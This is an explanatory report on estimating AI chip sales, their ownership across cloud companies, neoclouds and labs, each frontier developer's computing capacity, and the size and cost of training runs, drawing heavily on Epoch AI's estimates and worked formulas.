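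Nvidia's inventory could help explain the remaining 1.1 million chips. Companies record inventory at production cost, not selling price. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell chip costs $6,400 to produce, so each $1 billion increase in finished inventory represents about 156,000 unsold chips. Unsold chips could explain the whole gap only if finished inventory grew by about $7 billion during the quarter. A smaller increase would suggest that the estimate of Nvidia's packaging share or of TSMC's capacity is too high.

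## Dividing the chips among their owners

To divide Nvidia's chips among their buyers, analysts estimate each buyer's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, adjust for discounts and apply the result to the chip count. Nvidia publishes figures for groups of customers but doesn't name individual buyers, so each buyer's share comes from outside estimates.

### Direct and indirect customers

Nvidia's annual report gives the revenue shares of its largest buyers without naming them. In the year to January 2026, one direct customer accounted for 22% of total revenue and another for 14%, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. Direct customers buy from Nvidia itself. Some are cloud companies or AI developers, but many are server assemblers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro, which sell the finished servers to indirect customers. The 22% customer could therefore be an assembler rather than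 a cloud company such as Microsoft.

The revenue shares of direct and indirect customers also overlap, so adding them would count some sales twice. TechSpot reported that in the quarter to July 2025, two indirect customers each accounted for more than 10% of Nvidia's revenue, mainly by buying through its two largest direct customers.

Figures by country have the same problem. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 came from companies headquartered in Taiwan, where many server assemblers are based. Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data-center revenue from these companies was for end customers in the United States and Europe. It bases such estimates on purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data, so even Nvidia does not know exactly where every chip ends up.

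### What "about half" includes

Nvidia has often told investors that its largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, but it has changed which customers it counts. Epoch AI collected these statements and worked out which companies each one probably covers. It assumes that the revenue shares include indirect purchases.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's term | Share of data-center revenue | Companies probably included |
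|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | About 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | The same four |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | Just under 50% | The same four |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | The same four |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers | Slightly over 50% | The same four and Meta |

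Meta runs very large data centers but does not have a major cloud business, so the earlier statements probably exclude it. If four companies account for 50% of the revenue and Meta for another 10% or so, the five together account for about 60%. Their combined share therefore fell by several percentage points between July 2025 and January 2026, even though the reported figure rose from "about 50%" to "slightly over 50%".

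### Each company's share

Bloomberg's analysts estimated the largest buyers' shares of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated how many chips each company bought in 2024. Epoch AI combined the two sets of estimates and adjusted the shares for 2025.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of total revenue | Omdia: chips in 2024 | Omdia's counts as shares of total revenue | Epoch AI: share of data-center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: 2025 |
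|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | – | 125,000 | 4.7% | About 5% | 7–8% |

Bloomberg's percentages are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes products such as gaming chips, so they have to be converted to shares of data-center revenue. Data centers brought in about 88% of revenue in 2024, so a 9.5% share of the total is 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11% of data-center revenue. To compare Omdia's counts with Bloomberg's shares, Epoch AI scaled the counts so that the five companies added up to 45% of total revenue. Because the scaling fixed the combined share, Omdia's figures are evidence only of the companies' relative sizes.

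The 2025 shares also depend on Nvidia's statements. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had a combined 37% and Oracle had 5%, for a total of 42%, well short of the 50% that Nvidia gave for most of 2025. Epoch AI therefore raised the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle. It raised Oracle's the most because Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's and, since Oracle leases its data centers, went mostly on equipment. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI cautions that it relies heavily on the public part of analysts' research.

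### Testing a share against capital spending

An analyst can check whether a company's assumed share is plausible by comparing the implied purchases with its capex:

Nvidia's share of capex = company's share of Nvidia's revenue × Nvidia's data-center revenue ÷ company's capex

The table applies this test to Meta and Microsoft. It uses Nvidia's fiscal years 2025 and 2026 as stand-ins for calendar 2024 and 2025.

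| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-center revenue | $115 billion | $194 billion |
| Meta's capex | $39 billion | $72 billion |
| Meta's implied purchases at 11% | $12.7 billion (32% of capex) | $21.3 billion (30%) |
| Meta's implied purchases at 13% | – | $25.2 billion (35%) |
| Microsoft's capex | $76 billion | $118 billion |
| Microsoft's implied purchases at 21% | $24.2 billion (32%) | $40.7 billion (34%) |

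If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, the fraction of its capex going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025. Epoch AI thought this unlikely while AI was driving Meta's spending up so quickly, so it raised the share to about 13%. The fraction rose for Microsoft without any adjustment, and Epoch AI kept the company's share at 21%.

The case for 13% is reasonable but not strong. Nvidia's share of Meta's capex could have fallen if Meta spent more on buildings or on other companies' chips. A separate Epoch AI model, which estimates Nvidia purchases directly from capex, gave about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. On the other hand, Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips in 2024, about 12.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of Hopper sales, though it never confirmed buying them. The test is less useful for Google, which spends heavily on its own TPUs, and for Amazon, which also builds warehouses.

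### Correcting for bulk discounts

SemiAnalysis estimates that hyperscalers pay about 5% to 10% less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do, so they get more chips for each dollar than they would at Nvidia's average price. Epoch AI derives a correction for this that needs only the discount (d) and the hyperscalers' share of the market (h).

If other buyers pay a price p, hyperscalers pay p(1 − d). The average price is:

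h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − hd)

Dividing the average price by the hyperscalers' price gives the number by which to multiply their chip count:

(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50%, a 5% discount gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or 1.026. A 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.056. A hyperscaler whose share of revenue implied 100,000 chips would have about 102,600 to 105,600. The other buyers' counts would have to fall by 2.5% to 5% to keep the total the same.

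Strictly, h is the hyperscalers' share of chips, but Nvidia reports their share of revenue. Using the revenue share for h makes little difference. If hyperscalers accounted for 50% of Nvidia's revenue and got a 10% discount, the correction would come out as 1.053 instead of 1.056.

### Nvidia's new customer split

In May 2026, Nvidia began splitting its data-center revenue between Hyperscale and ACIE (AI clouds and other businesses). In August, it moved one unnamed company from ACIE to Hyperscale because the company's business model had changed, and revised the earlier quarters to match. The table compares Hyperscale's share of data-center revenue in the two versions.

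| Quarter ending | May version | August version | Revenue moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 45% | 57% | $4.7 billion |
| July 2025 | 58% | 59% | $0.3 billion |
| October 2025 | 59% | 69% | $4.8 billion |
| January 2026 | 54% | 68% | $8.4 billion |
| April 2026 | 50% | 57% | $5.2 billion |

Hyperscale's share was 56% in the October 2026 quarter. On the August figures, it had fallen from 57%, and from 69% a year earlier. It looks like an increase only when compared with the 50% that Nvidia first gave for April. Secwatch.observer's 195% growth rate for ACIE also fits only the August figures. With the May figures, ACIE would have grown by about 128%.

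The revenue moved also shows how much the unnamed company spent, which was $18.1 billion in fiscal 2026, or 9% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. The investor Gene Munster believes the company is SpaceX, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SPCX Now Accounts for 5% of Nvidia Revenue* (2026). Leong's *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (2026) reports that SpaceX now sells computing to other companies, which would fit a change in business model. The uneven purchases would also fit its AI subsidiary, xAI, which keeps nearly all its chips at two sites. However, Munster estimated that SpaceX accounted for about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the April 2026 quarter, or $2.4 billion, less than half of the amount moved.

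If the company is SpaceX, it probably owned more chips than the 550,000 or so H100e that Epoch AI estimated for xAI at the end of 2025. At the ratio of revenue to computing capacity estimated earlier for the October 2025 quarter, $18.1 billion would buy roughly 890,000 H100e. Epoch AI counts xAI's chips mainly as xAI's data centers start running, and nearly half of the spending came in the last quarter of the fiscal year, so many of those chips may not yet have been installed.

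The split is also a partial check on the shares in the earlier table. In the May version, Hyperscale made up 47% of data-center revenue in fiscal 2025 and 55% in fiscal 2026. Epoch AI's shares for the five hyperscalers total 53% for 2024 and over 55% for 2025, so its 2024 shares may be somewhat high. The comparison is uncertain because Nvidia doesn't list the companies in each group, and its old and new categories are hard to reconcile. For the April 2025 quarter, Nvidia originally put large cloud providers at just under 50%, but the May version gives only 45% for Hyperscale, which should also include Meta.

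A 56% share of the 1.7 million chips estimated for the October 2026 quarter is about 960,000. Correcting for the discount raises this to roughly 1 million chips, or 3.5 million H100e if Hyperscale customers bought Blackwell Ultra and Rubin in the same proportions as everyone else.

### CoreWeave's fleet

CoreWeave has disclosed enough for analysts to estimate its fleet without using Nvidia's revenue shares. It is the largest neocloud and probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips. Its S-1 gave both the number of chips it had installed and the power capacity of its data centers:

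| | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 53,000 | 70 megawatts |
| End of 2024 | 250,000 | 360 megawatts |
| Added in 2024 | 197,000 | 290 megawatts |

Dividing 290 megawatts by 197,000 chips gives 1,472 watts per chip. Nearly all the new chips were H100s and H200s, which are rated at 700 watts each. The rest of the power goes to other equipment such as processors and networking. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave reports IT power, the power drawn by computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads. Server specifications support this assumption, because they imply 1,454 watts per chip.

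In 2025 CoreWeave reported its power capacity every quarter but not its chip count. Capacity rose by 490 megawatts, to 850. Blackwell systems need more power per chip, about 2,080 watts for the first version and 2,258 for Blackwell Ultra. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It allowed a delay between sale and installation of one quarter at the start of the year and about five weeks by the end. The average comes to about 1,980 watts per chip:

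490 megawatts ÷ 1,980 watts = about 247,000 chips

That brings the fleet to about 497,000 chips, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. Scaling from Epoch AI's estimate for a large data center in Abilene, Texas, gives 734,000 H100e. CoreWeave's revenue is also roughly consistent with the fleet estimate.

The interval is probably too narrow. If a tenth of the 850 megawatts was ready but had no chips yet, the fleet would have about 43,000 fewer chips, enough to put it below the interval. Computing capacity also depends on the mix of chips. The power added in 2025 could have run about 333,000 H100s, but the 247,000 mostly newer chips provide much more computing capacity, which Epoch AI puts at 508,000 to 556,000 H100e.

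CoreWeave also owned chips that it had not yet installed. Epoch AI puts these at 79,000, but its total of about 520,000 chips for CoreWeave allows for only about 23,000. The smaller number is more plausible, since 79,000 chips would have supplied nearly all the capacity that Epoch AI expected CoreWeave to add in the next three months.

### Custom chips and AMD

Custom chips are easier to assign because the company that designs them usually owns them, even when it rents them to AI developers. Epoch AI assigns all Trainium chips to Amazon and all TPUs sold before 2026 to Google. Broadcom aimed to supply Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, or roughly 600,000 chips at about 1,700 watts each. Epoch AI expected that to be 10% to 20% of the year's production.

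The main evidence for AMD is Omdia's estimate that Meta bought about half of all MI300X chips in 2024, Microsoft about 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI considers the shares for Meta and Microsoft high, since two customers rarely account for 80% of a product's sales. It estimates Meta's 2025 share at 30% to 60%.

Including these chips makes ownership more concentrated and changes who owns the most. The five hyperscalers own about 60% of the computing capacity of Nvidia chips, but Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google bought fewer Nvidia chips than Microsoft or Meta but had the most computing capacity of any company because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI.

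### Chips without a known owner

After assigning chips to the hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave, Epoch AI has roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity left to assign. Dozens of smaller neoclouds may own most of it. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data-center revenue to "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States promote to build their countries' AI capacity. Neoclouds own many of those projects, so adding the two groups together would count some chips twice. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, and Chinese customers had legally bought about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia since 2022.

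Smugglers have also taken chips to China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they moved 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These chips are already in Nvidia's sales figures, so smuggling changes the estimate of who owns the chips but not the world total. Epoch AI assumes that the chips came from server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, which would leave its figures for the hyperscalers unchanged.

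The estimate combines two methods. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100e. Two cases, involving Supermicro employees and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that. Epoch AI reduces the total for allegations that may be false or overstated, then increases it for smuggling that nobody detected. If half of the alleged chips reached China, for example, and investigators had found a quarter of the trade, the total would be:

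282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000 H100e

Epoch AI's calculation gives a median of 530,000. The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10% and 80%.

The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. It gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an even wider interval because both the number of dealers and their sales are uncertain. The two methods partly rely on the same press reports, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

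Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the roughly $3 billion missing from Malaysia's records was all AI servers, with the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 170,000 H100e, more than half the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

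## Estimating how much computing each AI developer uses

The user of a chip can change without the chip being sold. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Tennessee, which has a capacity of about 280,000 H100e. SpaceX still owned the chips, but its AI lab could no longer use them. Estimates of ownership therefore give only a rough idea of what a developer could train.

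In 2025 OpenAI rented computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. xAI, now SpaceX's lab SpaceXAI, was the only major independent developer that owned most of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Google and Meta own far more chips than their frontier labs use. Google DeepMind shares Google's chips with search, advertising, YouTube and Google Cloud customers, and Meta Superintelligence Labs shares Meta's chips with the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

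Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the capacity available to each of these five developers for research, training and serving users. The estimates include chips that are installed but sometimes idle.

### From gigawatts to chips

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), gave the company's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. These are the company's own figures, though rounded.

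To convert these figures into numbers of chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips and added the same mix of models that Nvidia had been selling outside China about three months earlier, which allows time for installation. OpenAI mostly rents chips on contracts lasting several years, so older chips stay in its fleet as new ones arrive.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
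| Server power per chip | 1,275 watts | 1,833 watts |
| Including other computing equipment (14% more) | 1,453 watts | 2,090 watts |
| H100e per chip | 1.00 | 2.53 |
| H100e per megawatt | 688 | 1,210 |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. On average, that mix provides about 945 H100e per megawatt:

1,900 megawatts × 945 = 1.8 million H100e

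This corresponds to about 660,000 Hopper chips and 450,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI's full model gives a slightly lower median of 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The median is probably lower partly because the model includes some older A100 chips, which do less computing per watt.

The model also includes a 10% chance that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts covers cooling and other building loads as well as IT power. If it does, and the buildings draw 1.7 times as much power as the computing equipment (the top of Epoch AI's range), the same calculation gives only 1.06 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks the figure more likely covers IT power alone, partly because technology companies usually quote IT power and partly because the resulting count agrees better with OpenAI's spending.

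An analyst also has to update the chip mix each year. OpenAI's power roughly tripled in 2025, but its estimated computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold because Blackwell chips do more computing per watt. Using the Hopper figure for the whole 1.9 gigawatts would give 1.3 million H100e, about a quarter too few.

### From rental bills to chips

The other method starts with OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025:

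H100 equivalents = annual rate of spending at year-end ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

The full-year total is too low for this formula because OpenAI was spending much more in December than in January. Its spending grew by a factor of 2.4 between the two years. If it grew steadily at that pace, the rate at the end of a year is:

year-end rate = annual total × ln(growth factor) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ growth factor)

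For 2025 this gives $16.3 billion × 0.874 ÷ 0.583, or about $24.4 billion a year. The rate at the end of 2024 was about $10.2 billion.

Epoch AI's spending model gives a median of 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. At a rate of $24.4 billion, that median corresponds to a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour:

$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760) = 1.64 million H100e

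The price is plausible but slightly high. A SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025 found long-term rental prices equivalent to $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. Using those prices would raise the count to between 1.74 million and 2.14 million.

The medians from the power and spending models differ by only 6%. The intervals are wide, so such close agreement is partly luck, but it is useful evidence because the power model uses OpenAI's own figures and the spending model uses press reports.

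Prices can also change quickly. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, probably Blackwells with a capacity of about 280,000 H100e, which works out at $4.50 per H100e-hour. An analyst who assumed a price of $1.70 per H100e-hour would estimate about 740,000 H100e, more than two and a half times the likely capacity.

### Why the estimates for 2024 differ more

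For the end of 2024, the spending model gives a median of 506,000 H100e (interval 297,000 to 773,000) and the power model gives 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000). The intervals overlap, but the spending model's median is about a third higher.

The rental price may explain the gap. Spending of $10.2 billion a year would rent 506,000 H100e at $2.30 per H100e-hour, or 384,000 at $3.03. One-year H100 rentals cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to the low $2s during 2024, so the lower count would make sense if OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices under older contracts.

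Spending may also have risen unevenly. If OpenAI was spending $7.7 billion a year at the end of 2024 and then increased it sharply, a price of $2.30 an hour would also give 384,000 H100e.

Rounding to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts could put the power estimate off by 8% for 2024 and by less than 3% for 2025. Epoch AI still prefers it to the spending model for both years because OpenAI reported its year-end capacity directly, whereas the spending model derives a year-end rate from annual totals.

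### Anthropic and SpaceXAI

Anthropic had not published its power capacity for 2025, so Epoch AI relies on an OpenAI memo to investors that put it at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor, so its estimate could be biased, and Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Anthropic's fleet also needs a different conversion from power to H100e because it includes large numbers of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 used about 52% of the power and provided 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs. The average is about 865, which gives a median of 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only modestly, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

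Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with this estimate than OpenAI's was. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but had about 74% as much power according to the memo. If its spending grew steadily from $2.5 billion in 2024, it reached a rate of about $10.8 billion a year by the end of 2025. At OpenAI's implied price of $1.70 per H100e per hour, that would pay for about 720,000 H100e. To get 1.19 million, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.03 per H100e per hour.

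Some discount is likely because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent, and much of the new capacity may have arrived late in the year. Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic also supports a high figure, since it alone held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere.

For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI can count chips almost directly. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwells, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 Blackwells. Together, these chips provided about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Rented and smaller sites added perhaps 61,000. The main uncertainty is whether any of Colossus 2's second phase was already running.

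### Google DeepMind's share of Google

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about 69% of this capacity, or 3.4 million, was installed and running. It then has to estimate how much of the running capacity DeepMind used.

Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2025. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, she forecast "just over half" for 2026. It is unclear whether these shares refer to computing capacity, power or cost.

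The half that goes to Google Cloud isn't all for outside customers' own models. It also runs Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for businesses. The other half includes DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, along with search, advertising and other products. DeepMind's share of the whole fleet is therefore:

cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud + internal share × DeepMind's part of internal use

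Epoch AI's middle values give:

0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

Applying that share to 3.4 million H100e gives about 1.6 million. Only the 50–50 division comes from Alphabet. The 35% and 57% are largely guesses, and Epoch AI considers an overall share anywhere from 32% to 67% plausible. That range alone would put the estimate anywhere between 1.1 million and 2.3 million H100e.

Other evidence does little to narrow the range. Epoch AI thinks Gemini's business customers used less than 1 million H100e, because Google appeared to have a smaller share of that market than Anthropic or OpenAI. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research took about 40% of Google's entire capacity. That would be 80% of the half Google uses internally, leaving little for consumer Gemini, search and advertising combined. The share can also shift during a year, since Alphabet (2026) told investors in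 March that Google moves TPU capacity to wherever it is needed.

### What "Alphabet-level activities" includes

Another clue in Alphabet's accounts is the expense line "Alphabet-level activities". According to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, it includes staff pay and computing costs for developing the company's general AI models. It also includes philanthropy and some shared corporate costs, such as legal expenses.

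The line grew from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, AI research and development accounted for $15 billion to $20 billion a year of the line. It also estimates that computing costs DeepMind less than $1 per H100e-hour, because Google uses its own TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

If half of $17.5 billion went on computing at $1 per hour:

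$8.75 billion ÷ ($1 × 8,760) = 1 million H100e

This expense line covers research and development but not the chips that serve users. Alphabet doesn't say how much of it is for computing. If computing made up a third of a $15 billion expense, the estimate would be about 570,000 H100e. If it made up two thirds of $20 billion, the estimate would be about 1.5 million. Epoch AI treats the expense as weak support for a large DeepMind share and leaves it out of the main model.

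### Meta's lab and its recommendation systems

Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had about 1.7 million running. It assigns 52% of the running capacity to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33% to 81%. Adding about 91,000 H100e of rented capacity brings the median estimate for the lab to roughly 1 million.

Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommending posts and advertisements. The lab could still account for more than half of AI spending, because core spending also covers things other than AI. Suppose that 70% of Meta's capital spending was for AI and 51% was for the core business. The remaining 49% would go to generative AI, which would be 70% of AI spending. If the core business took 70% of capital spending instead, generative AI's share of AI spending would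 fall to 43%.

The 52% estimate therefore relies mainly on outside opinion. Some industry commentators thought recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips in mid-2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the year's new capacity went to the lab. Meta also began hiring heavily for frontier AI that year, which supports a higher share for the lab by December.

Meta's rented capacity was still small, as CoreWeave's accounts help show. Meta had signed a contract with CoreWeave worth an average of about $2.3 billion a year. But in the first quarter of 2026, only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of CoreWeave's $2 billion revenue. Meta therefore paid CoreWeave no more than about $200 million that quarter, a rate of about $800 million a year.

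### When a cloud company runs a developer's model

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their own cloud services, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI counts the chips that run the models for these services toward a developer's capacity only if the developer pays for them. Anthropic pays for the computing and records all the revenue, so its total includes these chips. OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's computing and recorded only 20% of the revenue, so its total probably excludes them.

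Following the accounts makes the estimates easier to build but makes Anthropic and OpenAI harder to compare. Epoch AI estimates that cloud companies' Claude services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's capacity in 2025. Microsoft's services running OpenAI models may have used up to about 25% as much capacity as OpenAI itself. The table shows how the choice affects the comparison.

| Chips counted | OpenAI (H100e) | Anthropic (H100e) | OpenAI's lead |
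|---|---|---|---|
| Those the developer pays for | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.5 times |
| All those running its models | Up to 2.18 million | 1.19 million | Up to 1.8 times |
| Excluding cloud companies' own services | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 1.6 times |

An analyst should count the cloud companies' services when estimating how much computing customers use to run a developer's models, but not when estimating possible training runs, because the developer may be unable to move the chips behind those services to research.

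### Five developers and the world total

In September 2026, Epoch AI published these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

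Its documentation gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000 H100e with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The order of the top two, DeepMind and OpenAI, is uncertain because DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's.

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Calculating their share of world capacity requires the number of chips running, which depends on how long installation takes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two.

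With a delay of one quarter, the five developers' combined total is about 6.1 million, or 38% of the world's running capacity. A longer delay lowers world capacity to 12 million, but it also reduces the number of chips that Google and Meta had running. Adjusting their labs' estimates lowers the combined total to about 5.6 million and makes the share 47%, compared with 51% without the adjustment.

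If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the 90% interval for their total is roughly 5.2 million to 7.5 million H100e, or 33% to 47% of 16 million. Epoch AI likewise concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's capacity. The rest served smaller AI developers, recommendation systems, image and video generation, and research in fields such as biology and robotics.

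Anthropic has probably gained on OpenAI since then. Its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

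## From computing capacity to training runs

With an estimate of how many chips a developer can use, an analyst can calculate how large a training run they could complete in a given time:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

For 100,000 H100s running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.40 × 8.64 million = 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

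The speed here is the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, which is half the 8-bit speed that defines an H100 equivalent.

The same relation gives the cost of a run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) divides a run's total FLOP by the FLOP one chip completes in an hour, then multiplies the result by the hourly rent for a chip, which they estimate at $1.50 to $3.00. The example run takes 240 million chip-hours, so it would cost $360 million to $720 million.

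### A check against Llama 3.1 405B

Few developers have published enough data to test the formula, but Meta did in July 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest model. Meta reported using up to 16,384 H100s for a total of 30.84 million chip-hours, with utilisation of 38% to 43%.

Meta's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP does not depend on the hardware. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training text. The model had 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

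6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware formula gives a somewhat higher figure:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The difference is about 16%, and lost time probably explains most of it. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and said the chips spent just over 90% of the time on useful training. Deducting 10% brings the estimate to within 4% of Meta's total. Averaged over all chip-hours, utilisation was about 35%, so an analyst who uses a developer's published utilisation should also allow for interruptions.

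### Utilisation and number formats

Utilisation counts only the operations that the model's arithmetic requires. Chips fall short of their peak mainly because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training by two Chinese developers. Their estimates are for Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections.

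Utilisation also depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts many problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. Generating those attempts uses the chips much less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Renting 100,000 H100s for 100 days costs the same at either extreme, but 20% utilisation gives 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 1% gives only 8.5 × 10²⁴.

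The number format can change the result by up to a factor of two. Denain and Wu assume 16-bit training unless a developer says otherwise, and MiniMax-M2 was the only exception in their sample. Some runs mix 16-bit and 8-bit operations. If half of the operations are 8-bit, the slower 16-bit half takes two thirds of the time, and the average peak speed is about 1,320 trillion FLOP/s, a third faster than 16-bit training alone. A simple average of the two speeds would overstate the increase as 50%.

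### How developers divide their computing

A developer cannot easily put all its chips into one run. The chips in a run have to exchange results constantly, which is much harder between distant buildings or between different types of chip. A run can span separate sites, as Google reported doing in 2023 when it trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers. But Anthropic's Trainium2 site in Indiana held only about 40% of the company's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, and much of the rest was chips from other makers.

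Developers also use most of the capacity for other work, such as serving customers, running experiments, generating synthetic training data and training models that they never release. The table shows the best evidence on how they divide capacity among these uses. The first four rows give spending on all computing, and the last two give only spending on computing for research and development (R&D).

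| Developer and period | Compute spending | R&D share | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% | – |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $8.9 billion | More than half | – |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | – | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | – | 12.3% |

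The 2024 figures for OpenAI come from press reports of documents that the company showed investors that September, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and total spending on R&D compute $5 billion. If the period was four years, the total was $7 billion and final training runs made up about 7% of it, rather than 9.6%.

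Epoch AI used the models OpenAI released to estimate the cost of their final training runs. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At about $2.10 per H100-hour, the middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, most of the roughly $480 million OpenAI spent on all its final runs.

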